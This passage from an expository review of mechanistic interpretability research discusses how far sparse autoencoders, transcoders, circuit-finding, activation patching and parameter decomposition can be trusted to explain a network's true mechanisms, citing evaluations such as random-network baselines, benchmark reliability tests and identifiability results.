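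Another commenter didn't think it mattered whether an SAE found "red" and "square" or "red square", because either way we learn that the layer represents these concepts, and we can get the effect of red by combining the effects of red squares and red circles. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error. Combining neurons in the right proportions would recover the features, they said, but finding those proportions is the whole task. The commenter replied that concepts people can understand are still a great improvement on neurons.

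This seems right if the goal is only to learn what information a layer contains, but it is less convincing for circuits. With ten colours and ten shapes, a later latent that responds to red would need one connection from a "red" latent but ten from the combined latents, one for each shape. The graph with combined latents would not show that shape is irrelevant.

A third reply was that derivatives solve the x² problem. The derivative of the output with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) for every input, which gives the right direction. The Apollo researchers accepted this, because derivatives contain information about what happens downstream and they argue only against doing without such information. However, dictionaries trained with this kind of information have been hard to optimise.

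An explanation of a network also needs to refer to its inputs. One commenter pointed out that we could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The Apollo researchers themselves said their examples were not a conclusive argument against working with activations.

### Transcoders that use a different mechanism

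A transcoder has to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can't ignore the layer's computation entirely. But it may produce the right output in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs using two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. With p at only 5% of the data, the transcoder already developed a latent for it, which adds this to the output:

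p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p · x = 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the latent correctly outputs p. The original network has nothing specific to p and needs three active neurons for this input, but the transcoder needs only one latent, so its sparsity penalty is smaller.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network raises its first output by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The special latent raises all three outputs by 0.1, so it would mislead anyone who used it to explain the first output's value.

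Olah found that these latents became more common with more repetition and with a stronger sparsity penalty. Internet text repeats many passages, such as software licences. But a real language model may have memorised some of these passages too, and a latent for one of those would accurately describe the model.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. In the toy model, this removed the special latent but left some of the ordinary ones slightly inaccurate. Olah doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real network, because superposition adds many small responses that a good explanation should leave out.

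Cross-layer transcoders have even more freedom because an early latent can write directly to later layers. To test this, researchers built a two-layer network by hand. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Its eight active latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table, so a graph of them would show one step where the network takes two. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases little when a latent that is already active writes to another layer.

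The same researchers found that in GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each covered one layer showed no such pattern. This suggests that the cross-layer transcoder was skipping intermediate steps, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits. Interventions on the original network, such as Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California, are a better check on intermediate steps.

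### SAEs trained on random networks

If latents reflect what a network has learned, an SAE should do much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

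- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers every time a token appeared, instead of its embedding

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and calculated their auto-interpretability scores. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. The test distinguished the two versions better in small models, where the random versions scored noticeably lower. By standard measures of reconstruction, the random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control.

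This may be because language is already sparse. Most words are rare, and even a random network gives the same word the same numbers each time it enters. Suppose the input is Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and z is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying the input by random weights keeps the same sparse list but changes the dictionary, so an SAE could still find latents for particular words. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that small random MLPs preserved this structure and sometimes made it sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers. The control lacks this structure because a word no longer has a consistent list of numbers.

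However, the latents from the trained and random networks differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a greater variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. This fits the idea that trained networks build up more abstract features, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss those features. But a latent for a single word can score as well as a latent for an abstract concept, so a good average score is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

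### Recovering known features

Another way to test SAEs is to invent the features first and see whether the SAEs find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

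They compared four popular types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. In a simpler setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with BatchTopK recovering 3 of the 3,200.

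The simpler setting is stronger evidence against trusting SAEs, because TopK's success there shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. With that information available, an SAE can still explain two thirds of the variance even though almost all of its directions are wrong.

Recovery is low in the realistic setting partly because the measure counts every feature equally, however rare it is. The SAEs mostly found the most common features. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that found only that 43% would therefore capture nearly all the activity in a typical activation. But it would miss the rare features, which matter to someone looking for signs of a dangerous behaviour that the model seldom shows.

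### Partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach there. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose dictionary directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns
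- a *frozen encoder*, in which the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose dictionary directions can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting value is at least 0.8

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test measures how well a single latent can identify a concept, such as a profession or a language. The causal editing test uses latents to change one fact about a thing, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

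These figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder achieved the scores for interpretability and causal editing, while the 0.69 for probing belongs to a frozen decoder whose random directions had been matched to the spread of the real activations. No baseline did that well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Squared length of dictionary directions free to change | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
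|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine 0.8 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine 0.9 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, random | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the data | 0% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 100% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

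The second column shows why the soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

new direction = 0.8 × old direction + 0.6 × something perpendicular

Squaring the two numbers gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so up to 36% of the squared length is free to change in training. If this learned part points straight at a feature, the cosine similarity with that feature is about 0.6, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to any given feature. They infer that these SAEs can't align with features, but their calculation doesn't rule out the weaker alignment of 0.6.

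The rest of the table supports this reading. Allowing just 10% of the squared length to change raises the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. Both measures therefore depend a good deal on what the directions have learned.

On probing, however, the completely frozen decoders did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones, so Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of this test holds up well. They suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

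The causal editing score is also misleading when measured from zero, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. One frozen SAE for another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. In the table above, the fully trained SAE is 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline, and the frozen decoders are only about 0.05 above it.

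"Match" is also too strong a word for the overall results. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and ran 30 comparisons for each measure across several models and layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't conclude that SAEs are useless. Perhaps their best evidence for that criticism is that the soft-frozen decoder's interpretability scores came within a few hundredths of the fully trained SAE's, despite clearly worse reconstruction.

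### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. In one check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For the usual version of single-latent probing, the scores from two individual runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to mean much. The trained and frozen SAEs differ by only 0.03, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which makes smaller gaps meaningful.

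Two tests did particularly badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. Researchers delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether the classifier for that category degrades more than the others. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, the scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that SAEs are better before they have learned much.

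Chanin also applied some of the tests to 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with 16,384 known features. With ten latents deleted, the scores for spurious correlation removal tended to rise with the SAEs' true quality (rank correlation 0.65). With 500 deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten deleted, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features and their exact activations, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

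Probing performed best. Its scores generally rose with true quality when the tasks involved features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. A version that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test overall, though it still had difficulty distinguishing similar SAEs. These results are compatible with those for frozen decoders, because a test can rank trained SAEs roughly correctly and still give random ones a high score.

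But SAEs can score near the maximum on probing without closely matching the true features. When the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing this way because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

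### Testing against a random network

A score is easier to interpret if we know what the same method would give when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from the misleading brain scan of a dead salmon. It proposes that researchers run their method on many randomised versions of a network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks tested)

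If four out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. With only 20 random networks, p falls just below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real one.

The paper applies this to linear classifiers that read information from activations. In BERT, an early language model, classifiers at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only classifiers at the middle layers did better than those trained on the randomised versions. The other layers may still contain this information, but a good deal of it is already available from the words themselves.

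The third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Earlier research had treated success at this kind of task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. So the model learns something about geography in its later layers, but much of the map is already in the embeddings.

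The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them, and a partly trained network can show when a feature appeared. The paper doesn't call for such tests in exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses, and it describes beating a random network as a low bar.

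A latent that clears this bar probably reflects something the network learned, which a high interpretability score can't show by itself. But it could still be the wrong unit. If a network has learned to recognise colours and shapes, a latent for red squares will have a clear description, outperform anything in a random network and change the output when added to the activations. Researchers have to test the later layers to find out whether they use colour and shape separately, for example by changing only the colour and checking that everything that depends on shape stays the same.

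## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Combined latents such as "red square" and separate latents for colour and shape can both reconstruct a layer without error, although they give different accounts of what the layer represents. If two contradictory explanations both pass a test, passing it can't establish either. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to interpretability, where it means that only one explanation of a behaviour meets the field's criteria. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

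### Two circuits for XOR

Their main example is XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
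| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of the output can distinguish the two circuits, but their intermediate values differ. The first circuit computes the same intermediate values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second computes different ones. Looking inside a network that computes XOR should therefore show which circuit it uses, if it uses either.

### What an exhaustive search found

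Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try nearly every explanation, which they did in two ways.

They first ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. A reading sets a threshold for each neuron, counts activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and must be consistent from layer to layer. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

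They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps of neuron values between runs after which the network and the algorithm still agree. With only two algorithms, they found 159 placements of these values with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

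A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways because researchers are free to choose the threshold above which it counts as on. In a second network of the same size, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it counts as on only when both inputs are 0. With a threshold of −0.003, it counts as on when at least one input is 0, so it would be interpreted as a different logic gate.

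The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in this second network, and these contain only six sets of thresholds. Within each set, the readings give some gates different names, but the gates so named would give the same outputs for every combination of values that the network produces by itself. Patching neurons separately could create the missing combinations and rule out some of the names. The circuit total also counts a circuit with a superfluous connection separately from the same circuit without it.

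Some of the tests were stricter than others. Perfect output from an isolated circuit corresponds to only one of the three criteria that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit. Their minimality criterion would probably exclude the superfluous connections, and their completeness criterion would count against a circuit that has a working duplicate elsewhere. Interchange interventions were also stricter. Only four of the 56 formulas for XOR of the permitted depth had a perfect placement in the second network, though more than one algorithm still passed even the strictest of these tests.

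The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The search skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network, so it undercounted the readings. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

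Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. When a network of fixed size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. A network that performs more tasks presumably has less spare capacity to fit an alternative. Language models are very large and perform very many tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger in them.

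Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. The part they searched had the same shape as their toy networks, with three neurons per layer, which weakens the result as evidence about larger networks.

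### Maps that can match any algorithm

These placements used whole neurons, but researchers often swap subspaces instead. They rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates between two runs, rotate back and let the network continue. Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unlimited freedom, some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

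- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

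These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail.

The idea of the proof is to give every input a serial number. In a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, (1, 2, 3) might be input 17 and (4, 5, 9) might be input 42. We then choose a map that turns the activations for the first input into the coordinates (17, 17) and those for the second into (42, 42). Each coordinate now identifies the entire input, so we can use it to look up any function of the input, including a + b or b + c.

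Next, we swap the first coordinate, which gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation it represents. If we hypothesize that the first coordinate stores a + b, the algorithm's answer is 9 + 3 = 12, and we choose an activation from which the network outputs 12. If we hypothesize that it stores b + c, the answer is 1 + 14 = 15, and we choose an activation from which the network outputs 15. Researchers could tell these hypotheses apart with the same two inputs when they simply copied an activation, but here both pass because the algorithm is in the map.

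Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of increasing complexity to test whether such matches occur in practice. One small network had to decide whether two pairs of items either both matched or both differed. They tested an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With rotations, the algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. With a nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested where the computation took place. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map achieved over 80% accuracy.

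They repeated this on the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the first or second name was repeated. A nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, since an untrained model can't do the task. The ability must have come largely from training the map. In the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect match only towards the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

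The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. New names are therefore a useful check, because a map can't get them right by memorising answers. Restricting maps to rotations also helps, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there are exceptions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

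### Patching along a dormant direction

Linear maps can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction v of length one:

patched activation = base activation + (p − q) × v

Here p and q measure how far the source and base activations point along v.

Suppose a layer has just two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which of two names comes first in the sentence, but later layers don't use it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *disconnected*. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary input but changing it would affect later layers. In this example, the source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0).

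Patching along the first direction gives (1, 0), but the output stays the same because it doesn't depend on that number. Patching along the second changes nothing, since both runs have a 0 there. If v is the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), then p is 0.71, q is −0.71, and the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The dormant number is now 1, so the output changes as if the network normally read the order of the names from this layer.

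Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names in the indirect-object task, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the behaviour according to Wang and colleagues' analysis. Makelov and colleagues also found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Such directions may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

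Makelov and colleagues didn't conclude that all such patches are unreliable. They also found a direction for name order in the residual stream, and supported it with further experiments on how the model uses it. Patching the whole layer is another helpful check. In the two-number example, this gives (1, 0) and has no effect. We should be suspicious when patching a single direction has an effect but patching the whole layer doesn't.

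In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that these directions simply reflect how networks represent things. The activations that inputs produce generally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, they said, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

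They illustrated this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, so the third activation carries the signal. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues remove its disconnected part and see whether patching along the rest still works. For the third activation, the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the rest, so a direction that everyone accepts seems to fail the test.

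However, this depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to increase the discrepancy. But with the rescaled direction, the patching formula gives 1 + 1.79 × 2.24 = 5, the same output as for the full direction. The example therefore counts against the unscaled version of the test but not the one in the code.

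Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments is stronger. In the MLP layers, patching along the directions that Makelov and colleagues found produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The patches shifted the logits but rarely changed the answer. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and routinely see much higher accuracy in their own work.

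The two sides are partly answering different questions. Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output, so someone can use it to control the model. But the model doesn't normally get the order of the names from that direction, because the state (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run.

### Dictionaries and circuits that change

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also raise the question of uniqueness, because researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction error rose or fell. They called a latent *novel* if it lowered the error, meaning that it contained information the smaller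 SAE lacked. If the error rose, the latent duplicated information already there, and they could instead use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Larger SAEs had both kinds of latents, and roughly a third were novel, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, to see whether latents are made of simpler parts. One latent for Einstein broke down into parts including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. Many of the parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

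These results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find a single correct list of features. But they show less conflict than the XOR experiments, since a dictionary that lacks a latent for a chemical element doesn't contradict one that has it. Leask and colleagues suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Circuits can also change when the behaviour stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), examined a popular method that estimates how much each connection in a model matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Paraphrasing the prompts that defined a behaviour markedly changed the resulting circuits. If a circuit is supposed to show how a model picks out the indirect object, it shouldn't depend much on the wording of the examples.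 A model could in principle handle different wordings by different routes, but then a circuit found with one wording would not explain how the model does the task in general.

### Unstated assumptions

Whether a result singles out one explanation depends on what we assume. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and treating a latent as a basic unit assumes that it has no simpler parts. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the ten well-known papers they coded had a section devoted to them, though six discussed some in passing. Five presented a score, such as the faithfulness of a circuit's output, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

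Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so we can't infer how common the problem is. Their second audit covers 30 papers and has two coders, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details. They again found no dedicated section, as expected, because abstracts don't have sections. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

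The audit can also be harsh on the papers. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that their circuit includes every route to the answer, even though Wang and colleagues used their completeness criterion to test for missing routes and reported large gaps.

Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on the numbers. They want anyone who makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. Economists already do something similar. Lin and Liu recognise that such lists could become boilerplate. A list also can't make an explanation unique, but it would show readers which experiment to try next.

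### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues themselves consider the reply that people may not need to choose between explanations that predict a model's behaviour equally well and help people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

This reply works well for SAEs of different sizes, and it justifies using a direction to steer a model even if the direction is normally dormant. It works less well for explanations that have only matched on the inputs tested so far, because they may differ on the next one. The two formulations of mechanics, by contrast, predict the same result for every experiment. The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

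### Claims that all the survivors share

A more cautious approach is to assert only what the surviving explanations have in common. The 24 readings of the XOR circuit differ in many ways, but in all of them one first-layer neuron computes whether both inputs are 0 and the other computes whether at least one is 0, though which neuron does which varies. The weaker claim that the first layer computes these two things therefore holds whichever reading is correct.

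This deals with disagreements among the known explanations. But nobody can list every rival explanation of a language model, and the explanations may agree on less as people find more of them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid listing interpretations by grouping them into classes. Two interpretations belong to the same class if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models belong to the same class before they know what algorithm either model uses.

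Their test makes variants of each model by altering parts outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then checks whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if the other model is closer just as often.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different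 circuits.

The method can show that an explanation of a small model probably carries over to a larger one, but not whether that explanation was right. To make the variants, researchers also need to know which parts lie outside the circuit, which is difficult if many different circuits pass the same test. The comparison of activations is linear, so it may miss similarities that a nonlinear map would reveal.

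### Subspaces instead of single latents

Two dictionaries may also contain different directions that span the same space. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, one SAE might have a latent for each day and another might have latents for weekdays and weekends. Both sets of latents could still span the plane that contains the circle. A claim about the plane would then hold for both dictionaries, even if they had no latents in common.

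The swaps by Leask and colleagues offer some support for this. Latents often had no one-to-one match, but replacing a group of latents in the smaller SAE with a related group from the larger one improved reconstruction on average. Groups may therefore be better units of comparison when latents split or combine. Comparing groups doesn't help with novel latents, which have no counterpart in the smaller SAE. It also doesn't rule out dormant routes, since Makelov and colleagues found that the same problem can affect subspaces of more than one dimension.

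### Certified circuits

The instability of circuits has a more technical remedy. Anani and colleagues take any method for finding circuits and run it 1,000 times, each time after randomly deleting some of the examples that define the behaviour. They keep the components that the method nearly always includes and leave out the ones that come and go. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would then stay the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

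r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example, and τ is how consistent the decisions must be. In the main image experiments p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which gives log(0.55) ÷ log(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Raising p to 0.9 would extend it to five changes but leave the method with only a tenth of the examples. With larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues reached guarantees of up to 59 changes.

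The certified circuits were also smaller. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they had 58% fewer connections than the uncertified ones and were just as accurate on similar prompts. For images, they were more accurate than the uncertified ones. Anani and colleagues infer that certification removes spurious features and keeps the ones that represent the concept.

In their image experiments, on one set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. But they tested the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile pictures. Also, a circuit that is right where the network is wrong poorly describes what the network does with those pictures.

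The guarantee prevents a few arbitrary choices of example from changing the circuit. But it covers only a limited number of changes, and rewording every prompt in a large set would usually exceed that limit. The certificate also applies to only one method of finding circuits, so another method could produce a different circuit with an equally valid certificate.

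## Can the weights be split into interpretable parts?

Researchers can fit contradictory explanations to the same activations partly because those explanations don't have to contain the network's own weights. Parameter decomposition adds this requirement by splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which the network uses only a few parts to process each input.

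### Splitting a matrix

The simplest part is a *rank-one* matrix, which consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. It measures how far the incoming activations x point along v, then outputs that multiple of u:

output of the part = (v · x) × u

Researchers say that the part reads from v and writes to u. They write a weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

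Every matrix has many such splits. For example, we could split the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second, so that (6, 2) becomes (6, 0) + (0, 2). We could also split it into a part that outputs the average of the two numbers twice and a part that outputs half their difference, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Then (6, 2) becomes (4, 4) + (2, −2).

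The inputs might give a reason to prefer one split, although the matrix alone gives none. If one of the two numbers is always zero, the first split needs only one part per input, while the second needs both. If the numbers are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true. Parameter decomposition uses this difference to choose a split.

### The 2025 methods

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025. Each part contained as many numbers as the whole network had weights, so storing a thousand parts took a thousand times the network's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most, ran the network with only a fixed number of them, and trained the parts to keep the output the same. Apollo Research reported that the method largely worked on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

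In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one parts, which require much less computation. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a more direct test, in which a part counts as unimportant on an input if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Their method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks they tried, including some on which the earlier method had failed.

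*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the new method to GPT-2, using just two sentences that the model completes correctly. It also warned that when the data use only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused parts. The resulting circuit may be neat and give the right answer without being the one the original model uses.

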